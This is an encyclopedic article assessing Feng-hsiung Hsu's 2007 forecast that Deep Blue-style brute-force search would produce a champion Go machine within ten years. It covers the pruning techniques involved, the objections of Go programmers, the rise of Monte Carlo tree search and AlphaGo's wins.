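# Feng-hsiung Hsu's 2007 prediction that brute-force search would beat a Go champion within ten years

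## What Hsu predicted in 2007

In October 2007 the engineer Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted that a machine that could play the board game Go at world-champion level "can be built within 10 years". Hsu had designed Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that Deep Blue's method, a massive search through possible moves that he called brute force, would also work for Go. He wrote that all the leading Go programmers belittled this method. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, within Hsu's ten years, but it used a method other than brute force.

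Hsu had been building game machines since 1985, when he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. He and fellow students built Deep Thought, the first chess machine to play at grandmaster level, and he then moved to IBM to develop its successor, Deep Blue. By 2007 he managed a hardware centre at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where he was organising a graduate student project to design the parts of a Go machine and test his ideas. If the tests went well, a full-scale attempt to beat the best human players would follow. He admitted to "more than a small personal stake" in the outcome.

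### Go, and how badly computers played it

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it. A stone and any friendly stones connected to it form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. When no useful moves remain, the player who controls more points wins.

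Working out who controls what is the hard part. A stone counts only if the opponent cannot capture it, and whether they can may depend on moves not yet played. Go players call this the question of life and death. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but a Go program, Hsu wrote, has to calculate several moves ahead just to establish that a stone is "really there in the first place".

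Go also offers more moves than chess. Hsu put the average at 200 or more per turn, while *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gave a typical figure of 38 for chess. Hsu's article describes the Go figure as nearly ten times the chess one, but on these numbers it is a little over five times. The difference compounds with every move a program looks ahead. The press release for Hsu's article, which survives as Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, used a ratio of six and estimated that after nine moves a Go machine would face about ten million times as many possibilities as a chess machine.

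Hsu recalled that when Deep Blue won, sceptics pointed out that the best Go programs could not handle a typical novice. Ten years later, he wrote, the programs "still can't beat good human players". Figures from Go programmers were somewhat more favourable. In *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, a thread that Shriver (2007) opened on the computer-go mailing list that October, one member reported that the leading programs MoGo and Crazy Stone held ranks of 2 to 3 kyu on a popular Go server. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up through the dan grades. Each step is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player receives at the start. A 2-kyu program was therefore about as strong as a decent club player, two steps below the lowest dan grade and far below a top professional.

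### What "brute force" meant

The chess and Go programs Hsu had in mind explore a game tree. The root is the current position, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each reply is a further branch. One move by one player is a ply, so a search 12 plies deep looks six moves ahead for each side. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position.

To choose a move, the program scores the positions at the tips of the tree and works backwards. It assumes that it will pick the branch with the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the one with the lowest. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, traced this scheme to the mathematician Claude Shannon. If the tree ran to the end of every game, three scores would be enough (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and the machine would play perfectly. No chess machine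 can search that far. Hsu estimated that the full chess tree holds about 10^60 positions, roughly a thousand times the number of hydrogen atoms in the sun. Programs therefore have to stop early and use an evaluation function, which scores a position without playing the game to its end.

Programmers disagreed for decades about which branches a program should follow. Many early researchers came from psychology or artificial intelligence and favoured selective search, in which a program examines only the moves that some rule or judgment marks as promising, as a human player does. This approach dominated thinking about computer chess from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, but according to Hsu it never got a program past Class C, the level of a typical keen tournament player. He attributed this to people being extremely good at recognising patterns, so that a program imitating them was competing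 where they are strongest.

Brute-force search follows every legal move to a fixed depth and scores the resulting positions with a simple evaluation. It became the dominant approach to computer chess in the late 1970s with Chess 4.x, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University. Hsu said such programs were easier to write and had fewer bugs and blind spots.

Even a brute-force program skips some branches, but only when there is reason to think they cannot matter. The standard technique is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a move leaves the queen open to capture. Once the program has found that the opponent can safely take the queen, it doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies, because the move is already worse than an alternative. If moves are searched in a good order, pruning cuts the growth of a chess tree from 38-fold per ply to about sixfold without changing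 the move the program picks.

Hsu described the method as a course "midway between selectivity and exhaustiveness". He wanted his machine to look 12 plies ahead in a game that typically lasts about 200 moves. Some of his first readers mistook this for an exhaustive search. On the technology forum Slashdot, prostoalex (2007), in *Cracking Go*, asked whether "exhaustive search of all possibilities" could conquer the game, and gave Go 10^60 potential endings, which was Hsu's figure for positions in chess. insideHPC's *Honestly, is nothing sacred?* (2007) repeated both the question and the number. Several Slashdot commenters dismissed the plan as silly before another pointed out that Hsu was not proposing an exhaustive search.

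### How Deep Blue played, and what Hsu took from it

The 1997 version of Deep Blue consisted of 30 IBM workstations driving 480 custom chess chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips could theoretically search about a billion positions a second, but the machine sustained 200 million because the processors spent time communicating and waiting for one another. At tournament pace, it searched nearly 40 billion positions for each move.

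Deep Blue searched in stages. One workstation searched the first four plies, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 workstations then divided up those positions and searched four plies further, which multiplied the number by about a thousand again, and the chips searched the last four. This covered every variation to about 12 plies. In forcing lines, where a player has few sensible replies, the software searched to about 40 plies. Deep Blue therefore used some selective search in addition to a complete search.

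A search that stops at a fixed depth may end halfway through an exchange of pieces. The program may then count a knight as won for a pawn when the opponent is about to take the piece that captured the knight. Deep Blue therefore searched past that depth, following captures and certain checks until the position settled down. It then counted material, with a pawn worth one point and a knight or bishop three, and added points for positional features that grandmasters had helped to choose. Hsu thought its judgment of any single position "probably was no better than a middling amateur's", but Deep Blue made up for this by evaluating so many positions.

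The special hardware made this possible. Processing one chess position could take up to 40,000 instructions on a general-purpose computer, so Hsu rated each chip as equivalent to a supercomputer running 100 billion instructions a second.

Hsu was first persuaded to build such machines by the results of Slate and Atkin's chess program. They believed that it played at Class C level, with a rating between 1400 and 1600, but when they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among Class A players, rated 1800 to 2000. The program improved because the faster machine let it look a little further ahead. Hsu reported that later measurements showed each extra ply added 200 to 300 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player wins about four games in five. In conference slides titled *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he plotted ratings against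 search depth, from the Bell Laboratories machine Belle at four plies, through Deep Thought, up to a "target zone" for Deep Blue. If the trend continued, a machine fast enough to search more plies would beat the champion.

The trend held, but less cleanly than that. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected a machine a thousand times faster than Deep Thought to play its first game in 1992, and thought its speed alone might make it stronger than any human in history. In 1996 Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their first match, but Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded afterwards that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, the team ranked speed second to putting as much chess knowledge as it could on the chip, in a form the programmers could adjust between games. In 2007 Hsu conceded that his conjecture about depth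 had proved only "partly true", since better evaluation and more selective searching had also raised the rating. But he still called substituting search for judgment the essence of the method, giving chess knowledge less credit than he had in 1999. That matters for Go, where judging a position is much harder than in chess.

### The forecast and its parts

Hsu opened his article with a ten-year forecast by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. Simon gave it on 14 November 1957 in an address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Allen Newell published their joint text as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reproduces the predictions. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar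 it from competition". He also predicted that computers would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

Computers took forty years to beat the chess champion, four times as long as Simon had predicted. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an exchange of emails between Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the equivalent position. In the lecture, he had based his optimism on heuristic programs, which use the shortcuts of human problem solvers, but the machine that finally beat the champion relied far more on calculation.

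Hsu chose the same ten-year span for a game that he agreed was harder for computers. He was more specific than Simon about how the thing would happen, and this leaves more to check. The article and its sidebar on Monte Carlo methods contain five claims that can come out differently:

1. Engineers can build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years, which means by October 2017.
2. Deep Blue's method, brute-force search, is enough to do it.
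3. The machine will run on special-purpose hardware, which Hsu thought could become a million times as fast as Deep Blue.
4. Monte Carlo techniques, which judge a position by playing many simulated games from it, "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans on the full 19-by-19 board.
5. A search speed of a trillion positions a second will do, about five thousand times what Deep Blue sustained.

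Hsu gave no probabilities for these predictions, but he was more confident in some than in others. He "believed" his predictions about the date and the method. His remark about Monte Carlo was a "hunch", which he limited to the full board because he knew the techniques had recently done well on a 9-by-9 one. The figure of a trillion positions was a "gut feeling" that depended on "some optimization". If it was right, builders could use FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, instead of expensive custom chips, and university students could build the machine.

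Hsu's main claim was that such a machine "can be built", which could be true even if nobody found the money or patience to build one. This is weaker than predicting that a computer will beat the champion by a given date. Hsu set a high bar for the machine, which had to play well enough "to beat any human player", but he committed himself to much less on whether one would appear. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the student efforts he was supporting in China would lead to a champion machine within the decade, and added only, "I certainly wouldn't bet against it."

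## Hsu's case for a Deep Blue-style Go machine

In IEEE Spectrum, Hsu accepted that Go's larger search tree and the extra computation needed to score each position together look intractable "at first glance". He proposed to shrink the tree with better pruning, reduce the computation for scoring by reusing earlier results, and handle the rest with faster chips.

### Shrinking the tree

The 12-ply search that Hsu wanted would cover 200^12 sequences of moves, or about 4×10^27, if there were 200 moves to consider at each turn. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, a machine would take more than 600 billion years to score them all.

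Alpha-beta pruning removes most of these lines. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, illustrates it with a tree three plies deep. Suppose the machine is examining one of its possible moves. The opponent has two replies, and the machine has two answers to each. After the first reply, the answers lead to positions worth 5 and 4 to the machine, so it would take the 5. After the second reply, the first answer it examines leads to a position worth 6. The machine can skip the other answer, because the second reply already gives it at least 6, and the opponent would choose the first reply to hold it to 5.

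How much the program saves depends on the order in which it looks at moves. In Marsland's tree the skipped answer is worth 1, and if the program had started with that one, it would have had to examine the other too. If the program always tries the best move first, it examines only 2W^(D/2) − 1 end positions in a tree with W moves per position and an even depth D. For 12 plies of Go, that is about 1.3×10^14. Hsu used a simpler rule, the square root of the full number, which gives 200^6, or 6.4×10^13. Chess programs get close to a good order with rules that take little computation, such as trying captures first. Hsu did not say what rules would put Go moves in a good order.

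After alpha-beta pruning, the Go tree is still far larger than the chess tree. Hsu wrote that one might expect to need a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue to reach the same depth. With 200 moves in Go and 38 in chess, the factor is about 21,000. It would be a million if Go offered ten times as many moves as chess.

To close the gap, Hsu turned to null-move pruning. Deep Blue did not use it, although Murray Campbell, one of the technique's inventors, was on the Deep Blue team. The program has the player to move pass, so that the opponent moves twice in a row, and then searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If the player who passed still stands well, the program abandons the line, on the assumption that a real move would have been at least as good.

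Hsu gave the example of a line in which the program has just won the opponent's queen and the opponent has replied. The program then passes and searches two plies less deeply than it would after a real move. If the opponent can do no damage even with a free move, the program has won the queen without giving anything up, and it can skip the full search of its own moves. In the terms of Marsland's example, passing gives a minimum value for the position, and the program stops searching the position when that minimum exceeds what the opponent could hold it to in another line.

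Null-move pruning assumes that moving is always better than passing. Chess has positions, known as zugzwang, in which every legal move makes the player's position worse. The program overrates these positions because it counts on a pass that the rules forbid. Hsu considered this the main risk of the technique in chess, but argued that it "doesn't matter" in Go, where players may pass.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008) point out in *Verified Null-Move Pruning* that the shallower search may also stop before a threat becomes visible, a risk that the right to pass does not remove. They tried several depth reductions on 434 chess positions with a forced checkmate in four moves. With a reduction of one ply their program found 433 of the mates, with two plies 385, and with three 379. On 353 positions with a mate in five, it found 347, 292 and 286. Checking each cut with a further search recovered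 most of the missed mates, bringing the three-ply version up to 431 and 340, but it made the tree up to about twice as large. Hsu's article does not discuss missed threats, and Go seems at least as exposed to them, since capturing a large group can take a long sequence of moves.

Using null moves again inside the shallower search, which Hsu called recursive null-move pruning, shrinks the search tree the most. He estimated that this, combined with alpha-beta pruning, cuts the branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of moves. That is about 3.8 for Go, compared with six for chess under alpha-beta pruning alone. A 12-ply search would then end in about 200^3, or 8 million, positions. Hsu concluded that a machine no faster than Deep Blue could search 12 plies deep in Go, provided it did not have to score the final positions properly. On these numbers, the search would take 0.04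 seconds.

The fourth-root rule was optimistic even for chess. In tests on 869 middlegame positions, with a reduction of three plies, David-Tabibi and Netanyahu found that the search tree grew 3.1- to 3.2-fold with each extra ply, compared with 2.5-fold under Hsu's rule. At ten plies, their program examined about 9 million positions per test position, a thousand times as many as the rule gives, though that count includes positions inside the tree and captures beyond the tenth ply. Hsu's conclusion would hold even if the Go tree were also a thousand times larger than he estimated, because searching it at Deep Blue's speed would take 40 seconds.

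A machine with this much pruning may not use "the same method" as Deep Blue. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu credit null-move pruning with ending the dominance of brute-force programs in computer chess, and call Deep Blue "probably the last brute-force searcher". Hsu's Go machine would have been more selective than Deep Blue, but he still counted it as brute force. That seems fair, because the program would drop a line based on what a search had found, not because a move looked unpromising.

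### Scoring the positions

Most of the computation in scoring a Go position goes into determining which groups of stones are alive or dead. Hsu estimated that this requires searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions per group, and that a typical game may easily have more than ten unsettled groups at once.

If the groups were independent, the machine could analyse them one at a time, searching at most ten million positions for ten groups. But whether one group lives can depend on whether its neighbour does. Hsu compared this to a gunfight in which a cowboy aiming at another notices a rifleman on a roof aiming at him. In the worst case, the machine has to search every combination of lines in all ten groups, so the numbers of positions multiply. Scoring one position could then require searching (10^6)^10, or 10^60, positions, the same number that Hsu gave for the complete tree of chess.

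His remedy started from what human players do. They work out once whether a group is alive, remember the answer, and don't check again without a good reason. Chess programmers had tried something similar, called the "method of analogy". Adelson-Velsky, Arlazarov and Donskoy (1988), in *The Method of Analogy*, note that a game-playing program often examines the same thing many times, while a person who has studied a situation once applies the conclusion to similar ones. But a seemingly insignificant change in the position can alter the outcome, so a programmer has to define exactly which changes matter to which lines.

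Hsu described how a program can do this with maps of the board. Suppose the program finds early in the search that White can capture Black's queen with a bishop. It stores that line with a map of the squares the pieces move from and to. When a similar position comes up elsewhere in the tree, the program checks whether anything has happened on those squares. If nothing has, it copies the stored line instead of searching again. Hsu called this grafting.

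In chess this gained nothing, because it made the tree three or four times smaller but storing, finding and applying the results slowed the program down by the same factor. On TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, one member remembered the method as "way too expensive back then". The method also worked only for very short lines or lines made up mostly of checks, escapes from check and captures. Once a line contains more than one ply in which a player has a free choice, the map soon covers most of the board, and almost any move makes the stored result unusable.

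Hsu expected better results in Go because the board is much larger and most fights occupy a small part of it. If the life of a group in one corner depends on 30 points, a move on any of the other 331 leaves the stored result valid, so the program can reuse it in a large share of the positions in the tree. It could therefore graft the deep lines that life-and-death questions require. The program could also use the maps to identify which fights affect each other. Where two maps have no point in common, it can settle the fights separately, and the total computation is the sum of the two searches.

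With such techniques, Hsu thought it "conceivable" that a machine could score a whole position by examining no more than 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions, the same number needed to settle a single group. This step reduces the number from 10^60 to 10^6, but Hsu proposed it cautiously and had no measurements from Go to support it.

Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post replying to Hsu, criticized this step. It argued that he underestimated how intricately a local position depends on its surroundings, and that tracking which stored results were still valid would itself take a lot of time. In chess, this kind of bookkeeping had already cancelled out the gains. Hsu knew this, and suggested doing it in special-purpose hardware or finding further ways to prune the tree.

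### The hardware

Deep Blue's chips were made with a 0.6-micrometre process that Hsu called "kind of creaky even in 1997". By 2007 chipmakers were starting production at 45 nanometres, about 13 times finer. Hsu argued that a single chip could now be as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, and more than 100 times as fast with better technology and design.

Running 480 of these chips together, as Deep Blue did with its own, would give at least another factor of 100. Using 100 rather than 480 allows for losses like those that held Deep Blue to about a fifth of its theoretical speed. Hsu expected a further factor of 100 from ten years of Moore's law, the tendency of chips to hold more and more transistors. Multiplied together, these gains would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, or about 2×10^14 positions a second.

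Hsu's allowance for Moore's law, a factor of 100 in a decade, was generous, though only by a factor of three. The press release in Reliable Plant describes the law as a doubling every two years, which gives a factor of 32 in a decade, while a factor of 100 requires a doubling every 18 months. Hsu also assumed that a chip could process Go positions as quickly as chess positions.

Hsu's argument depended on a millionfold speed-up over Deep Blue. If scoring a Go position means searching up to a million positions, a machine that fast can handle a tree as big as Deep Blue's in the same time. Hsu then assumed that the best Go players calculate about as deeply as the best chess players. If so, the machine would play Go as well as Deep Blue played chess. He could cite measurements of how much strength each extra ply added in chess, but he offered none for Go.

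### How much room for error Hsu had

The times per move in the table follow from Hsu's figures for a 12-ply search with 200 moves per position, though he did not calculate them himself. For comparison, Deep Blue used about three minutes a move at tournament pace.

| Assumptions about pruning and reuse | Final positions in the tree | Positions searched to score each one | Positions searched per second | Time per move |
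|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-move pruning works as Hsu estimated | 8×10^6 | 10^6 | 10^12 | 8 seconds |
| Null-move pruning leaves a tree 1,000 times larger | 8×10^9 | 10^6 | 2×10^14 | 40 seconds |
| Alpha-beta pruning only, costly scoring | 6.4×10^13 | 10^6 | 2×10^14 | 3.7 days |
| Alpha-beta pruning only, cheap scoring | 6.4×10^13 | 10^3 | 2×10^14 | 5 minutes |
| Null-move pruning works, but ten groups interact and the program cannot reuse results | 8×10^6 | 10^30 | 2×10^14 | more than 10^15 years |

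If everything went as Hsu hoped, a trillion positions a second, his "gut feeling" figure, would be plenty. Even if his estimate of the savings from null-move pruning were a thousand times too optimistic, the faster machine would still choose a move in under a minute. Without null-move pruning, it would come close to a playable speed if scoring positions took little computation, though Marsland's exact formula would double the times for alpha-beta pruning alone.

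Hsu had no such margin on the reuse of life-and-death results. The last row of the table already uses his lowest figure, 1,000 positions per group, and no plausible improvement in hardware would make the machine fast enough. Even if only two groups interact, rather than ten, and each requires a million positions, scoring takes 10^12 positions and the machine needs about 11 hours a move. With three groups, it needs more than a thousand years. Faster chips could do little to offset this growth, so Hsu's case depended mostly on whether fights on a Go board stay separate enough for a program to settle them one by one.

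### The student project

When Hsu's article appeared, he was still looking for Chinese graduate students to design the preliminary machine that would test these ideas, according to Reliable Plant. No published account of the project's results has turned up in English or under Hsu's Chinese name, 许峰雄. *Go at Facebook* (Kierulf, 2015) mentions Path of Go, a Go program Microsoft released for its Xbox console in 2010, but there is no sign that it came out of Hsu's project.

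## The Go programmers' objections and their Monte Carlo alternative

By the time Hsu's article appeared, several Go programmers had already tried null-move pruning in their programs. They compared their experiences in the mailing-list thread that Shriver opened. Few defended Hsu's method, and several thought the best Go programs already used a better one.

### Null moves in Go programs

Erik van der Werf had experimented with recursive null-move pruning in his program Magog. The pruning made the search tree much smaller but consistently made the program play worse. Magnus Persson's program Viking searched deeper with null moves, but he never saw it play better, though he said his code might have had a bug. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, remembered other programmers who had failed to make the technique work.

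Coulom and Don Dailey, who ran a server where Go programs played each other, blamed the shallower search that follows the pass. Dailey wrote that threats in Go tend to be "very indirect and distant", so they are even easier to miss than the checkmates that David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's chess program overlooked.

Eric Boesch objected instead that almost every move is better than passing for much of a Go game. Andrés Domínguez replied that null-move pruning relies on exactly this assumption, and made the same point as Hsu about zugzwang. Dailey agreed that the assumption was safer in Go than in chess and found it ironic that null-move pruning worked less well in Go.

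Boesch expected few cutoffs because the program can abandon a line only once one side has fallen behind by about a whole move, which takes at least two poor moves by that player. He estimated that for roughly the first 20 moves of a game, an average move is worth more than two-thirds of the best one, so it takes about three poor moves by the same player, or six plies of search, before cutoffs become common. Cutoffs near the bottom of the tree save little because little of the search remains.

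Hsu's plan could have survived this objection if it had been the only one. If null moves saved nothing in the first six plies of a 12-ply search and then worked as he estimated, the tree would have about 23 billion final positions, roughly 2,800 times his figure. Even if scoring each one required examining a million positions, his fastest machine would choose a move in just under two minutes.

The loss of playing strength is harder to answer, but it partly reflects how badly the programs of the time evaluated positions. Coulom worried that the evaluation function might miss long-term threats. Hsu wanted to run a life-and-death search at every final position, which might catch some of them. Dailey thought null moves could perhaps work if the evaluation was sensitive to the urgency of a threat, though he doubted it. Magog and Viking are therefore evidence against Hsu's machine only to the extent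 that its evaluation would also have missed such threats.

Boesch also pointed to Suzie, a chess-style Go program by the chess programmer Chrilly Donninger and the Go programmer Peter Woitke. Donninger reported that Suzie won 60 percent of its 9-by-9 games against GNU Go, which was rated nearly 700 points below MoGo. Boesch therefore put Suzie about 600 points behind the best programs, a gap at which the weaker player wins about three games in a hundred. He presumed it would do much worse on the full board. Suzie is the closest thing from that time to a direct test of chess methods in Go, but its results are weak evidence of what a machine with Hsu's hardware and reuse of results could have done.

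Dailey still thought that nobody had explored alpha-beta search to its full potential in Go. In his experience, a Go program could discard many moves without ruining the search, whereas a chess program had to be "paranoid" about what it discarded. He suggested using patterns to remove most moves near the ends of lines and restoring them closer to the root. Even Dailey, the programmer most open to alpha-beta, was therefore proposing selective search rather than brute force.

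### Proving that stones are alive

The Numenware blog post called Hsu's idea that calculating several moves ahead would be enough to evaluate a position "completely wrong", arguing that deciding which stones live is essentially as difficult as playing the game. It concluded that nobody could write an adequate evaluation function for Go, even one a million times slower than those in chess programs.

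Hsu had already conceded this for the worst case, in which many groups interact. The two sides disagreed about how often real positions come close to that case, and neither had measurements.

Boesch pointed out in the thread that it is often easy to guess whether a group lives but very hard to prove it. Any Go player knows that a black stone in the centre of an empty board can live, but Boesch bet that nobody would prove it within five years, even with a computer. He had seen the problem in MadLab, a program that searches for proofs in local fights. It solved some tricky problems very quickly, but in many harder ones it found the key move and then got bogged down proving that it could capture the remaining stones. A chess program rarely has this trouble, because the winning side usually gains material, which even a crude evaluation function can recognise.

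This is a serious problem for Hsu's estimate that settling a group takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. The figure may be reasonable for a group the opponent has already enclosed. In a running fight across open space, the program may be unable to reach a proof, and then it has no result to store and reuse. Boesch thought that "a glance or 100 Monte Carlo simulations" might reveal the answer in such positions.

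### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Go program to judge moves by simulation, Gobble, in the early 1990s. It played many random games from a position and preferred the moves that won most often. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, explain that Gobble was much weaker than the conventional programs of its day because it did not combine the simulations with a tree search. Programmers made that combination in 2006, a year before Hsu's article. The resulting method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps until its time runs out:

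1. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree it has built so far, choosing each move by a rule that weighs its past results against how often the program has tried it.
2. When it comes to a move it has not tried, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. From that position it runs a playout, a fast simulated game in which it picks moves for both sides, largely at random, until the game ends.
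4. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through on the way down.

The best-known rule for the first step is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. If a move has won w of its n playouts, and the program has run N playouts from the position in total, the move's score is

w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

and the program tries the move with the highest score. The first term is the share of playouts won. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often, and the constant c sets how much the bonus counts.

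Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 playouts from a position with two possible moves. One move has won 60 of 80 playouts, so it scores 0.75 + 0.24 = 0.99. The other has won 12 of 20 and scores 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08. The program tries the second move next, despite its poorer record, because 20 playouts are weak evidence of how good it is. If that move keeps winning 60 percent of the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about 11 more playouts the program returns to the first.

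The tree therefore grows much deeper along the most promising lines than elsewhere. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto similarly explain that a move that has won 65,000 of 100,000 playouts is a safer choice than one that has won 7 of 10.

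Judging positions by playouts removes the need for an evaluation function, which was the main obstacle to alpha-beta search in Go. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a review of the new methods in Communications of the ACM, the best evaluation functions for Go judged positions at a beginner's level. A playout continues to the end of the game, when the dead stones are mostly off the board and the program only has to count. One playout is poor evidence because both sides play badly, but if White wins 70 percent of several thousand playouts, White probably has the easier position. Playouts are also fast. Couëtoux and colleagues give a target of about a millionth of a second per move. At that speed, a 300-move game takes less than a thousandth of a second.

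The strong programs used more Go knowledge than this. Plain UCT tries every legal move once before it tries any move twice, which wastes hundreds of playouts on a 19-by-19 board. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) describes how programs instead ranked the moves in advance, using patterns from professional games. MoGo also credited a move with the results of playouts in which the same player made it later. With this extra information, MoGo played best with c set to zero, so it dropped the uncertainty bonus.

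MoGo's playouts also used patterns, and often answered a move with one nearby. Making the simulated players stronger could make the whole program weaker. Their strength mattered less than keeping the playouts from favouring one side.

Playouts were weak in capturing races, where exact calculation matters most. In these fights, which Hsu wanted his machine to work out precisely, two groups can each survive only by killing the other. Rimmel and colleagues note that playouts may give each side about a 50 percent chance even when one is clearly winning, because random moves miss the sequence that decides the race.

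A programmer could not simply add Hsu's null-move pruning to UCT. Coulom pointed out that UCT does no alpha-beta pruning, so a null move could not produce cutoffs. Alpha-beta depends only on which of two moves is better, whereas UCT also depends on how much better it is, and Coulom saw no reasonable way to estimate how much a pass loses.

### The argument about scaling

Chris Fant wrote in the 2007 thread that Hsu "loses credibility" with his hunch that Monte Carlo techniques would matter little on the full board. Steve Uurtamo thought the hunch was accurate, since there was no evidence yet that the techniques could produce a machine that would beat the best players.

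David Fotland, who wrote the conventional program The Many Faces of Go, suspected that Monte Carlo programs did better against other programs than against people, because they played strange moves that his program had no knowledge of but a person could punish. Boesch then cited the ranks of 2 and 3 kyu that MoGo and Crazy Stone had earned mostly against people. Fotland put his own program at 4 to 6 kyu and accepted that both programs were stronger than his against people too.

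The larger disagreement was about how much programs would gain from faster computers. Dailey's data showed that each doubling of computing power improved a program's rating by a nearly constant amount, and he saw no reason for this to stop. He wrote that people had wrongly predicted for decades that chess programs would stop benefiting from faster computers.

Uurtamo replied that the tests covered only weak programs. Almost any curve looks straight over a short stretch, so steady gains by weak programs are weak evidence that stronger ones would improve at the same rate. He thought programs needed to improve by about 15 stones to beat the best humans. He also argued that the full board poses problems that do not arise on a 9-by-9 board, such as when to trade a large area for a slightly larger one elsewhere.

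Dailey was more optimistic. He thought special hardware could soon reach the lower amateur dan ranks, but his "hunch" was that beating the top human players would take a few decades. He wrote that this was too far ahead to predict which technique would succeed, though it would probably be a new one. Dailey, the main advocate of Monte Carlo in the thread, rejected Hsu's method and was much more pessimistic than Hsu about the date.

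### Handicap games and new forecasts

The programmers could soon measure their progress in games against professionals. Go programs had started from a very low level. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave The Many Faces of Go 29 handicap stones and won. The table lists the main full-board wins by Monte Carlo programs, drawn from Rimmel and colleagues, *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, and the match list at computer-go.info.

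| Year | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8, then 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 5, then 4 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 |

The wins alone make the programs look stronger than they were. Later in 2009, four leading programs played Chou with seven handicap stones each, and none won. Zen lost to Yoda with four handicap stones on the same day that Crazy Stone beat him.

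Robert Hearn of Dartmouth College used the result of the game against Kim to estimate how long programs would take to match Kim without a handicap, and he posted the calculation to the computer-go list in 2009. One of MoGo's programmers had told him that doubling its computing power let it win 63 percent of games against the slower version. Hearn took that as half a handicap stone, so a full stone would need four times the computing power, or about four years of Moore's law. Kim thought he would have had a hard game giving eight stones, so Hearn estimated that closing the gap would take 32 years and about 65,000 times the computing power.

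Hearn found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable" to him. He noted that the calculation did not account for improvements in the Monte Carlo method, but guessed that they would save only about a decade.

The handicap fell from nine stones to four in less than four years. At Hearn's rate, that would have taken 20 years. MoGo had played Kim on what the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes as an 800-node supercomputer, and Zen beat Takemiya on four PCs with a total of 22 processor cores. Single games against different opponents are a rough measure, but most of the gain must have come from better programs rather than faster hardware.

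Then progress slowed. The best programs still received a four-stone handicap against top professionals in 2014, and in March 2015 Crazy Stone lost to Cho Chikun with a three-stone handicap. Results in even games against amateurs were mixed. Zen beat John Tromp, a 2-dan amateur, 3–1 in January 2012, a little over a year after Tromp had beaten The Many Faces of Go 4–0. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014.

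Forecasts from these years varied, and some came close to Hsu's. Phil Straus recalls in the American Go E-Journal's *Your Move/Readers Write* (2014) that Hans Berliner, a computer chess pioneer, looked at a Go board during the 1997 Deep Blue match and said "maybe in 20 years", which meant 2017, the year of Hsu's deadline. Around 2004, Schaeffer believed that a computer would not beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime, but by 2014 he found it plausible that one soon would. Coulom, whose program had just beaten Yoda, told Wired in 2014 that winning without a handicap would take "maybe ten years".

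In January 2016, shortly before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which built the program, said many researchers had thought beating a top player was another five or ten years away, according to Science News' *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*.

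## How AlphaGo won, and which disputed points it decided

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. In October 2015 it won a formal match against Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, by five games to none, though it lost two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. An improved version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none in May 2017.

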